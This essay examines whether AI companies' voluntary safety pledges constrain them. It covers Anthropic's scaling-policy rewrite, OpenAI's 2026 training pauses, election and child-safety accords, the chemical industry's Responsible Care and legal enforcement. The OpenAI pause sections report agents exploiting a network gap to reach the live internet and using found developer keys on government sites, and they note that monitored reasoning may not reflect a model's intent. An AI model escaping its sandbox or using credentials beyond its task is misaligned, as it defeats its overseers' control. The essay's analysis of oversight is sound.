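Google openly withdrew one of its best-known promises. In 2018, thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles listing applications the company would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance that violated international norms.

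Google deleted the whole list in February 2025. AI companies were competing for defence work by then, though no single contract forced the decision. In a blog post, two senior Google executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead it. They also argued that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

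Human Rights Watch objected that Google had replaced a clear limit with much vaguer language. The new language does seem harder to check, because an outsider could more easily recognise a weapons contract than judge whether human oversight was "appropriate". Google's argument, though, is about whether the ban was a good idea. Someone who thinks democracies need the best AI for their defence could support the change and still regret that employees who had relied on the 2018 promise had no say in it.

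The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, like Google, had banned military applications and that they gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original scaling policy used AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic would pause if the safeguards for the next level were not ready in time. In 2023 the company also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In 2025 *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* noted that the company had reached ASL-3, but its latest policy still had no public definition of ASL-4. Anthropic later said it had deliberately left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models.

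The promise to pause became harder to keep as those higher levels approached. The levels were generally expected to require protection against government-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would need that protection within two years. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, found that the strictest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible". Keeping the promise might therefore have meant pausing for years.

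On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped it and adopted the present split between its own plans and its recommendations for the industry.

#### The company's reasons

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The policy contains the same argument, that a careful developer may make the world less safe by pausing alone, and GovAI identifies this as the main justification for the rewrite.

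Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. Speaking for himself in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that he had pushed for the change for about a year and would have wanted it even without new evidence of danger or a worse political climate.

Karnofsky argues that policies like Anthropic's were never meant to make one company pause alone. When he developed the idea with METR in 2023, he wanted the policies to press companies to build safeguards, give governments tested practices they could later require, and increase agreement about the risks. METR's proposal already included an escape clause for a developer whose competitors did not pause. Karnofsky accepts that many people understood Anthropic's policy as a promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

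Karnofsky's next reason is that targets only motivate people if they can reach them. The ASL-3 rules required Anthropic to stop people from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. This was difficult but possible, and staff in many departments worked on it. The expected ASL-4 rules seemed so far out of reach that the company could only try things that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope. He compares this to a runner, who will go faster when trying to beat a personal record than when trying to beat the world record.

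The promise also put pressure on the company to find that its models lacked dangerous abilities, which distorted its judgement. Karnofsky expects the company's risk reports to be more honest now that a bad result has less drastic consequences.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, after paying for a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone". A company that paused there would give up its competitive position over a danger it couldn't demonstrate. He thinks it would look deluded and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. He also thinks a proposal that everyone stop is more believable from a company that is winning the race.

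Finally, he explains why Anthropic changed its pledge before a pause was due. Waiting would have taught other developers that a company can scrap such a promise as soon as it becomes inconvenient, so he preferred to change it early and give reasons.

#### Was the promise ever a constraint?

Many critics drew that lesson from Anthropic anyway. Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that such policies would "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in Anthropic's policy, and asked people to accept that he had been right to call it empty. One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was willing to accept this but asked where Yudkowsky had said it in advance.

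Other critics instead accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the commitments the company abandoned include one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post recalled that Anthropic employees had told him to treat the policy as an explicit commitment and hold the company to it. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose comments he had found consistent. So the escape clause may have been clear to the people who designed the policy, but some of their colleagues seem to have presented the policy as a much firmer commitment.

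Critics who call the pledge empty are largely right about the promise to pause. Such a promise matters when a pause is due, and Anthropic withdrew it before then. People who had counted on it for protection lost it just as the models were becoming more dangerous. Karnofsky nearly concedes this, since he doesn't believe such a policy would make any frontier company stop for long on its own.

But the policy as a whole did constrain Anthropic. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models as hard to trick without this policy or one very like it. This is an insider's judgement, though he is also quite critical of the policy's other effects, such as drawing attention to the theft of model weights and away from more ordinary security work.

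His complaint about distorted judgement is also evidence that the promise had some force, because employees who thought it was empty would have felt no pressure to avoid triggering it. They presumably expected that crossing a threshold would force the company either to pause or to break its promise publicly, either of which would hurt. The promise made it harder for the company to go ahead, even if it might not have stopped it in the end.

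#### Revising a promise

Karnofsky wants people to judge a revised policy on its merits, without assuming that a looser one is worse. There are good reasons to allow revisions. A company that made a rule in 2023 for the models of 2026 had to guess what those models would be like. If it guessed wrong, its safety staff may spend their time complying with a rule that no longer reduces much risk, and their colleagues may come to resent safety work in general. Companies that expect to be condemned for any change will also promise less next time. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had expected it to be so hard to revise.

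However, people rely on companies' promises when they take jobs, choose suppliers or decide that a law can wait. They can't see most of the evidence that persuaded a company to change its mind, and the company usually profits from the change. Karnofsky points out that the rewrite took a year of effort, so Anthropic can't revise its policy at will. But outsiders can't observe that effort, and Anthropic published four more versions with smaller changes in the following five months.

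For these reasons, it seems sensible for outsiders to be suspicious at first when a company loosens a promise, and to let the company overcome that suspicion. Anthropic did a fair amount to overcome it by announcing the change before needing it, explaining what had gone wrong, and adding public reports.

It is less clear that Anthropic had to drop the pause completely. It could have promised, for example, to stop for a few weeks whenever a model crossed a threshold, so that outsiders could review its safeguards. Karnofsky would probably answer that he has very little confidence in anyone's ability to define in advance when pausing alone is a good idea. That objection is stronger against a pause of several years than against one of several weeks, and OpenAI carried out two short pauses later that year.

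The new policy also depends more on the company's good faith. Karnofsky acknowledges that nothing in the text forces a company to write a good risk report, and that the flexibility to do the right thing also allows a company to do nothing. He hopes outsiders will compare the companies' reports and put pressure on those with the worst.

### Conditions tied to competitors

OpenAI added a clause about competitors in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic made its own safeguards depend on other companies. Google DeepMind also has such a clause.

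METR's 2023 proposal shows how demanding such an exception could be. A developer could continue despite the danger only if it had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and had told its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. OpenAI's clause requires the company to say almost the opposite, that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This sounds stricter, but it means OpenAI would never have to tell the public that it was doing something dangerous because others were.

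Anthropic's policy is closer to METR's idea, since the company would have to publicly explain any decision to go ahead with high-risk systems. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute, said companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Karnofsky had already rejected a similar description of Anthropic in February. He says the company has kept the option of pausing and would not want to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide slowdown looked possible.

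He doesn't expect much from Anthropic's own promises about competitors, which he describes as mainly a way to signal intentions. One reason is that a company can't easily find out how well its competitors protect their models, especially models they use only internally. OpenAI has the same problem, because its clause applies only once it has confirmed what a competitor has done. OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it announced its August pause, although Anthropic was carrying on.

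### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic accepted a large cost to keep its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the model without restrictions set by a supplier.

Anthropic refused to lift the limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that current models were too unreliable to run weapons without human control, and that mass surveillance of citizens was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

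Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, with different results. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

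The government's argument creates a problem for any company that wants to restrict how customers use its models. To enforce a restriction, the company needs some control over the model after selling it, and a military customer can see that control as a threat.

Critics on the other side think Anthropic's limits are too narrow. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised the company for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. Anthropic had also once banned military applications much more broadly, so in 2026 it was defending what remained of a stricter position. Even so, its decision to keep those two limits is a costly signal in the sense described earlier, because it could have avoided the government's penalty by giving them up.

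### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI twice stopped important training in 2026. These pauses were costly, but they count as kept pledges only if the company had already promised them.

The August pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face and the first warnings about Astra. OpenAI stopped different kinds of work at different times. Immediately after the break-in, it paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. The restrictions on Astra and the two-week pause in reinforcement learning were additional measures.

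Altman presented this as consistent with OpenAI's promises, writing that "we always said we would take action" if models' abilities outpaced safety work. For Astra this is largely true. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. The framework calls for extra safeguards during development once a model is "forecasted to reach" the Critical level, but for a halt only once the model reaches it. OpenAI didn't conclude that Astra had reached that level until 1 September, so in August it arguably had to add safeguards but not stop.

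The two-week pause went further and covered the latest models intended for release, which may have included Astra. OpenAI explained the pause without citing a rule, writing that it "wanted to take the time necessary" to meet higher standards and needed an approach that extended beyond the current framework.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. This suggests that the company may have needed to convince its own employees, among others. But Axios noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was really stopping, since much of their work continued.

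Anthropic didn't pause, although some of its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after the company accidentally gave them internet access. In a report published days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic argued that its most capable models didn't need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards described there. By then, its policy no longer promised to pause alone. The fact that OpenAI had kept its rule and Anthropic had dropped one doesn't fully explain why only OpenAI paused, because the companies also had different models and incidents, and OpenAI's rule explains only part of what it did.

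OpenAI made a new promise along with the August pause. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring finds concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, its safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that the written reasoning OpenAI monitors doesn't always reflect what a model is trying to do. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said OpenAI had designed its training to reduce this risk.

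### The second pause, in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. The agent was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that run. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models.

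The company said its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption had proved false, so the company wanted to confirm that it had closed the gap and test the system again.

OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that agents had found developer keys and used them to get data from the Department of Education, though the data turned out to be public. Other agents had reposted freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. The timing makes it hard to tell how much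 public pressure influenced the decision. There was also pressure not to slow down, since President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

The framework didn't clearly require a pause on this scale. It says that if safeguards aren't working as expected, OpenAI will check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient.

| What OpenAI stopped | Relevant earlier promise | Did the promise require it? |
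| --- | --- | --- |
| Research runs with code execution or internet tools, after the Hugging Face incident | Review safeguards that aren't working | No, only a review |
| Work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, August | Add safeguards during development when a model is forecast to become Critical | Largely |
| Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models, August | The same promise, if Astra was among them | At most in part |
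| The training run that reached the internet, September | Pause after a serious alert that staff can't dismiss, under the August procedure | Possibly, if monitoring raised such an alert |
| All other training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models, September | Review safeguards that aren't working | No, only a review |

OpenAI therefore chose to make most of the stoppages without an earlier promise requiring them. This is encouraging in one way, because a company that only wanted to comply with its framework could have done less. But no earlier promise set the conditions for starting again either. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it alone decided whether it was confident. It ended the pause on 1 October, six days after announcing it, and from then on ran its frontier training without live internet access. It also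 told the Associated Press that it expected to pause again as AI develops.

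## Do pledges change what companies do?

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 went further than its earlier pledges required. But a company can also keep a pledge by doing only what it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't know whether a pledge changed a company's conduct, because nobody can observe what the company would have done without it.

Comparing companies that sign a joint pledge with companies that don't can't easily show whether the pledge changes what they do, because companies choose whether to sign. A company that already does most of what a pledge requires has the least to lose by signing.

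### Signers and non-signers

Suppose several AI developers pledge to block dangerous requests more often, and testers send the same requests to every developer's models a year before the pledge and a year after.

| | Requests blocked before | Requests blocked after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signers | 70% | 85% | +15 points |
| Non-signers | 50% | 62% | +12 points |
| Difference | 20 points | 23 points | 3 points |

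The signers improved by 15 points after the pledge, but the non-signers improved by 12 points without one, perhaps because better filters had become available. Subtracting the second change from the first leaves 3 points as an estimate of the pledge's effect. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Testing the models only after the pledge would be misleading, because the signers were 23 points ahead by then but had already been 20 points ahead before they signed.

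The method assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the pledge, which could easily be false. A company that has just hired a large safety team might sign because it knows its results are about to improve, in which case some of the 3 points would have come anyway. Non-signers might also copy the signers. If copying accounted for 5 of their 12 points, they would have gained 7 without the pledge. The pledge would then have added 15 − 7 = 8 points for signers and 5 for non-signers, and the 3-point estimate would leave out most of its effect.

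The comparison also depends on the measure used. The signers did much better in proportional terms. They halved the share of dangerous requests they let through, from 30% to 15%, while the non-signers cut theirs by about a quarter, from 50% to 38%.

Most evidence about AI pledges includes no measurements from before companies made them. Wang and colleagues, for example, scored companies on a single date, so the higher scores of Frontier Model Forum members can't show that joining made them more careful.

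### The Munich election accord

In February 2024, a group of technology companies announced a joint pledge at the Munich Security Conference that was not part of any government list. It covered convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that misrepresent candidates or election officials, or that give voters false information about how to vote. The 27 signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

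The companies promised to take eight steps "through 2024". They would develop ways to identify AI-generated media, assess their own models for election risks, try to detect deceptive content on their platforms, and respond to what they found. They would also share methods with each other, tell the public what they were doing, consult outside experts, and help educate voters.

*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (AI Elections Accord, 2024) required little that was clearly new. The companies promised to be "working toward" attaching machine-readable labels and "seeking to" detect deceptive content. They also promised to continue investing in labelling technology and talking to experts, which presumably means they were already doing both. Models meant mainly for research or business customers were exempt. The companies promised transparency but did not commit to a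 report by any particular date.

In *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, checked what the companies had reported. It used replies to a letter that Senator Mark Warner sent in May 2024, updates on the accord's website that September, and replies to its own questions in December.

About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, but fewer than half posted an update on the website, and only twelve answered the center. On average, a report covered about five of the eight commitments (66.4%). Six companies responded all three times: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

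The answers varied in quality. Google described information panels for voters and gave a figure of €25 million for part of its work. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not say what those teams had done.

These results measure the companies' reporting rather than their behavior. The Brennan Center took every claim at face value. *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that a rating of "not met" meant either that the company had sent no report (65.5% of such ratings) or that its report had skipped the commitment (34.5%). Anthropic, for example, was rated "not met" on public education because it told Warner about seven other commitments and left that one out.

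The assessment also has no comparison group, so it can't show what the accord added. Microsoft had published its own commitments on political deepfakes in 2023, before the accord existed. The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the outcome of a major election in 2024, but that doesn't show that the accord prevented it from doing so.

#### After the accord expired

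The accord's eight steps ended with 2024. Warner (2026) wrote to companies in March asking for new public commitments before the US midterm elections. He called the accord, similar voluntary efforts and state laws "some of the only meaningful interventions" against manipulated media. A month later, an elections specialist at the Center for Democracy and Technology urged platforms to renew their 2024 promises, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026).

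Some companies instead published their own plans. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic had published new statements that June and that Google had recently updated a page. Microsoft appeared to have published nothing new for the 2026 elections.

Brennan Center researchers tested six companies' image generators in the spring of 2026 and again in October. Only one company showed real safety improvements, according to *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026). That company was apparently OpenAI. ChatGPT had sometimes produced realistic fakes in response to prompts about election fraud, but now it answered with cartoons, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). Google's Gemini had stopped putting a visible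 watermark on its images. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled.

None of this broke the accord, which had expired and had never required a visible watermark. But Google, Meta and OpenAI had all signed it, and by late 2026 their practices were diverging, so a company's signature was a poor guide to what it did two years later.

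Tests like these are a better way to measure pledges than the companies' reports, because outsiders can send the same prompts to signers and non-signers, before and after a pledge, without permission. If someone had run them in 2023 and again in late 2024, it would be much easier to tell whether the accord worked.

### Safety by Design

A second joint pledge has a stronger reporting duty. In April 2024 ten companies committed to principles for preventing AI from producing child sexual abuse material. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, organised the pledge with All Tech Is Human, another nonprofit. The ten companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI (Polgar, 2024, *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*). Invoke, which runs an image-generation platform,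 joined that July.

Under the principles, a company developing a model should keep abuse material out of the training data and test whether the model can produce it. When releasing the model, the company should guard against abusive use. After release, it should keep its services from spreading harmful tools and invest in research on new protections.

Every signatory also agreed to report its progress regularly. According to Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, the organisers recommended reporting every three months, but some companies agreed only to annual reports. Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic, all fairly small, chose quarterly reports. The eight others, including all the large developers, reported annually.

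The first annual *Safety by Design* report (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) covers April 2024 to April 2025. Companies could answer Thorn's survey, point to a report they had already published, or do both. Thorn didn't audit the information, and it compared a company's actions with its promises only if the company agreed. The table shows what seven of the eleven companies reported about keeping abuse material out of their training data.

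| Company | What it reported | Thorn's comparison with the promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Was still setting up automatic matching against lists of known abuse material; had begun to filter sexual images collected from the web | None |
| Google | Filtered data at several stages; found abuse material before training in 2025 and reported it to the US clearing house for such cases | None |
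| Meta | Filtered its data sources, except those that people had fully reviewed or that came from platforms with standard protections | None |
| Mistral AI | Had checked all its datasets, but did not disclose how accurate its filters were | None |
| Metaphysic | Had people review every item; found no abuse material | No gap |
| Civitai and Invoke | Developed no models of their own, so had no training data to check | No gap |

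A tally of companies with "no gap" would count them equally, even if they did very different amounts of work. Metaphysic had people examine all its data, while Civitai and Invoke met this part of the pledge without doing anything.

Google reported the most concrete benefit. Its filters removed illegal material before a model could learn from it, but it isn't clear that the pledge was responsible. Google also reported that many of its datasets came from sources that already had child-safety protections, such as Google Search.

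Anthropic's answer is less flattering but better evidence of change. A year after signing, the company was still putting one of the basic protections in place, which suggests that it was doing something new. It might have done so without the pledge, especially as its models gained the ability to work with images. Anthropic's models didn't produce images, so a gap in its filtering was less dangerous than the same gap at a company that sold an image generator.

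Even the date of the pledge is a poor dividing line for a before-and-after comparison. Thorn and All Tech Is Human's *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content* describes a working group in which leading AI companies had helped to define the protections since July 2023. A comparison starting in April 2024 would miss part of the pledge's effect if a company began to change its practices while drafting it, and would overstate the effect if the company agreed only to protections it already planned.

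Thorn's *Safety by Design* (October 2025) presented the first year as a success. The companies promised to report regularly, so outsiders can ask each of them for its second annual report, covering the year to April 2026. The election accord gave outsiders no comparable reporting date.

### What happened in the chemical industry

There are better data on an older pledge, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. American chemical companies created it in 1989 after a decade of bad publicity, some of it about the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

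Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required steps such as running a waste-reduction programme, but each company set its own targets. Each company also assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment, which no outsider had to check. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by the time of the main study it had never expelled one for this reason.

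Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) used the reports that American factories must by law file on their releases of toxic chemicals. It followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987, before the programme began, to 1996. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

The researchers weighted each chemical a plant released by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size making a given kind of product, and measured how far each plant was above or below that amount. This way, a plant didn't look bad merely because it was large or made products that cause more pollution.

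#### Who joined, and what changed

The companies that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than the rest. They also polluted more than comparable companies, whereas the usual worry is that careful companies are the ones that pledge. A heavily polluting company had more to gain from the programme's good reputation, and could point to its membership if something went wrong.

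Membership didn't make the companies improve faster. In King and Lenox's main analysis, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members, relative to what their size and products would predict. When the researchers instead compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That second test used relatively little data, because it relied only on companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. King and Lenox are cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, and more confident that it didn't speed up its members' progress.

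They also ran a version of the before-and-after comparison described above. The industry as a whole improved faster from 1990 than before, but almost all of the acceleration came from non-members. Members kept improving at about their earlier pace. The industry's toxicity-weighted pollution fell by nearly half over the whole period, so a member could truthfully have claimed large reductions since it signed. Without figures for non-members, those reductions would have looked like a success for the pledge.

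Several explanations are possible. Members may have felt less pressure once the programme made them look alike to outsiders. King and Lenox also suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by directing critics' attention to companies outside it. Comparing the two groups would then understate the programme's effect. Members may also have reported their early pollution more fully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The statistical models explain little of the variation between companies, because pollution often falls suddenly when a plant installs new equipment.

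#### Outside checks

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the findings by saying the programme had since replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme "with third-party verification". Lenox attributed the industry's overall progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency.

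The reply describes new rules but not their effect on pollution. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that the more successful industry programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and that effective ones are backed by pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. He adds that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. If so, a critical study with good data improved the programme more than its original promises had.

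King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry, whose association inspected its members. It twice passed its findings to the federal nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whom they cite, credits this system with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. There were also few nuclear operators, and regulation limited competition between them.

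#### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like the chemical industry's codes, AI safety frameworks prescribe procedures and let each company decide much of what counts as enough. The two industries also had similar reasons to act together, since one company's disaster can damage the reputation of all. The Joint Commitment of September 2026 has no penalties, much like Responsible Care in its first decade, but it includes an outside auditor from the start.

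AI differs importantly from the chemical industry in having few leading developers, and journalists and researchers watch their every major release. A chemical company could go unnoticed among 1,500 others. In this respect AI is closer to nuclear power, though AI companies compete much harder and no federal agency can shut down their models the way the nuclear regulator could close a plant.

King and Lenox also measured routine pollution rather than accidents, because accidents were too rare to reveal much about a company. Their results therefore can't show whether Responsible Care made another Bhopal less likely. Most frontier AI pledges are about rare catastrophes, so even a perfect study of everyday AI failures wouldn't show whether the pledges make those catastrophes less likely.

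AI also has no equivalent of the government's toxic release records, but researchers could build a modest one for the Joint Commitment. They could test its six signatories, along with Microsoft and Amazon, which are not signatories, before the deadlines in December and January and again a year later. They could then compare how the two groups changed. Eight companies are too few for firm conclusions, and Microsoft and Amazon might hire auditors anyway to keep up with the signatories. But the comparison would be better evidence than the signatories' own accounts of their progress.

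### Indirect effects

A pledge could also change conduct in ways that comparing signers with non-signers misses. Supporters of industry programmes have long argued that, even without penalties, such programmes work through embarrassment, shared values and the spread of good methods. King and Lenox tested that argument in the chemical industry and found that these forces weren't enough. There is some evidence of similar effects in AI, but only from individual cases.

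**Employees gain a standard to appeal to.** An engineer who wants more time for testing has a stronger case if the company has publicly promised the tests. The best evidence from AI is Karnofsky's judgement that Anthropic's models would have been easier to trick without its scaling policy, though he helped to design that policy. OpenAI's Superalignment team had an even clearer standard in the company's 20% computing pledge. The team reportedly didn't get the computing power, but the pledge made the shortfall newsworthy when the team's leaders left. Appealing to a pledge probably works best when managers already partly agree, or when losing the employees would hurt the company.

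**Companies may copy their competitors' pledges.** Eleven other developers on METR's list published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, but governments and lawmakers were also asking for them, so it is unclear how much Anthropic's example contributed. It is also easier to copy a framework than the work behind it. Companies can copy looser rules too. OpenAI had a clause about competitors before Anthropic did, although Karnofsky gives other reasons for Anthropic's change.

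Non-members in the chemical industry progressed faster than members, which could be because pledges influence companies that haven't signed them, but there are several other possible explanations. If AI pledges mainly affect companies that haven't signed, the signers will look no better than other companies, and critics may wrongly conclude that the pledges had no effect.

A company that hires people and builds tools to keep a promise may continue the practice after the original reason for it has gone. If Microsoft stopped publishing its transparency report, for instance, it would now have to explain why. King and Lenox cite a study of 16 chemical plants, which found that Responsible Care had the most influence at plants that already had an environmental programme. Pledges may therefore strengthen existing routines more easily than they create new ones.

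The election accord allows a rough test of this idea because elections continued after its promises ended. Bernard reports that before the 2026 midterms, OpenAI still attached hidden labels to its images and Google still watermarked its AI products' output. Those practices outlasted the accord, but Google had developed its own watermarking technology and both companies had other reasons to use such labels. Safeguards that depended more on each company's current priorities, such as refusing to make a fake government document, were less stable. In October 2026, Democratic lawmakers warned technology companies about "backsliding" on election security, according to *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

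## Can a company be held to its pledge in law?

Breaking a safety pledge isn't illegal in itself. But a company can face legal consequences if a statute requires it to follow its own rules, if it misled customers or investors about its safety work, or if it wrote the pledge into a contract or its charter. For instance, the Joint Commitment carries no penalties, but a signatory that falsely announced it had hired an independent auditor could face a deception claim.

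| Route | What someone has to show | Who can sue | What the company risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | A large developer broke its own framework, missed a required report or made a false safety statement | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | A developer of the most capable models failed to assess or reduce large-scale risks | The European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
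| Federal consumer law | A claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | The Federal Trade Commission | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it |
| State consumer law | Broadly the same | State attorneys general and, in some states, people with losses of their own | $2,500 per violation in California, $10,000 in Florida |
| Securities law | A false or misleading statement of a fact that matters to investors | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Damages and fines |
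| Contract | The company broke a term of the contract | The other party | Damages or loss of the contract |
| Public benefit status | Directors failed to weigh the company's public purpose | Shareholders with a large enough stake | A court order |

### Laws that make companies follow their own frameworks

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the change with a short reason, according to PolicyRisk. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework even if the breach harmed nobody. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) lists the other violations: failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, and making a prohibited statement.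 The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Whistleblowers can bring their own suits over retaliation, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains.

An earlier version of the bill set the maximum penalty at $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis, but legislators cut it to $1 million. They also dropped a requirement that developers publish risk assessments of models they use internally, so the state now receives confidential summaries instead. Gallagher doubts that $1 million will deter a company like OpenAI, which was worth $730 billion when she wrote. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes,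 according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. An official finding that a developer had broken its pledge would probably hurt it more than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and is due to take effect in January 2027. When Governor Hochul signed it, her office said the maximum penalties were $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's attorney general can seek these penalties from developers that make false statements or fail to file required reports.

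California doesn't appear to have collected a penalty under SB 53 so far, though The Midas Project has twice publicly accused OpenAI of violations. The first accusation, over GPT-5.3-Codex, depends on how one reads OpenAI's framework. In the second, reported by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the group claims that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control" dangers, and did not do so. This accusation should be easier to settle, since an investigator could start by asking OpenAI for the documents.

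### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but didn't use its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with the law. Instead, shortly before the law took effect, it published a less detailed document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher objects that this leaves the detailed promises voluntary and the legally binding text vague. She expects the rest of the industry to follow if the company with the strongest reputation for safety treats the law as "an exercise in minimizing its commitments".

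When Anthropic announced the compliance framework in December 2025, it described the scaling policy as its voluntary account of best practice, which could go beyond legal requirements or differ from them. Amodei's defence of the policy as flexible also supports keeping it separate from legal requirements. A company trying new safety procedures will sometimes make mistakes, and it may be less willing to experiment if each one could cost $1 million.

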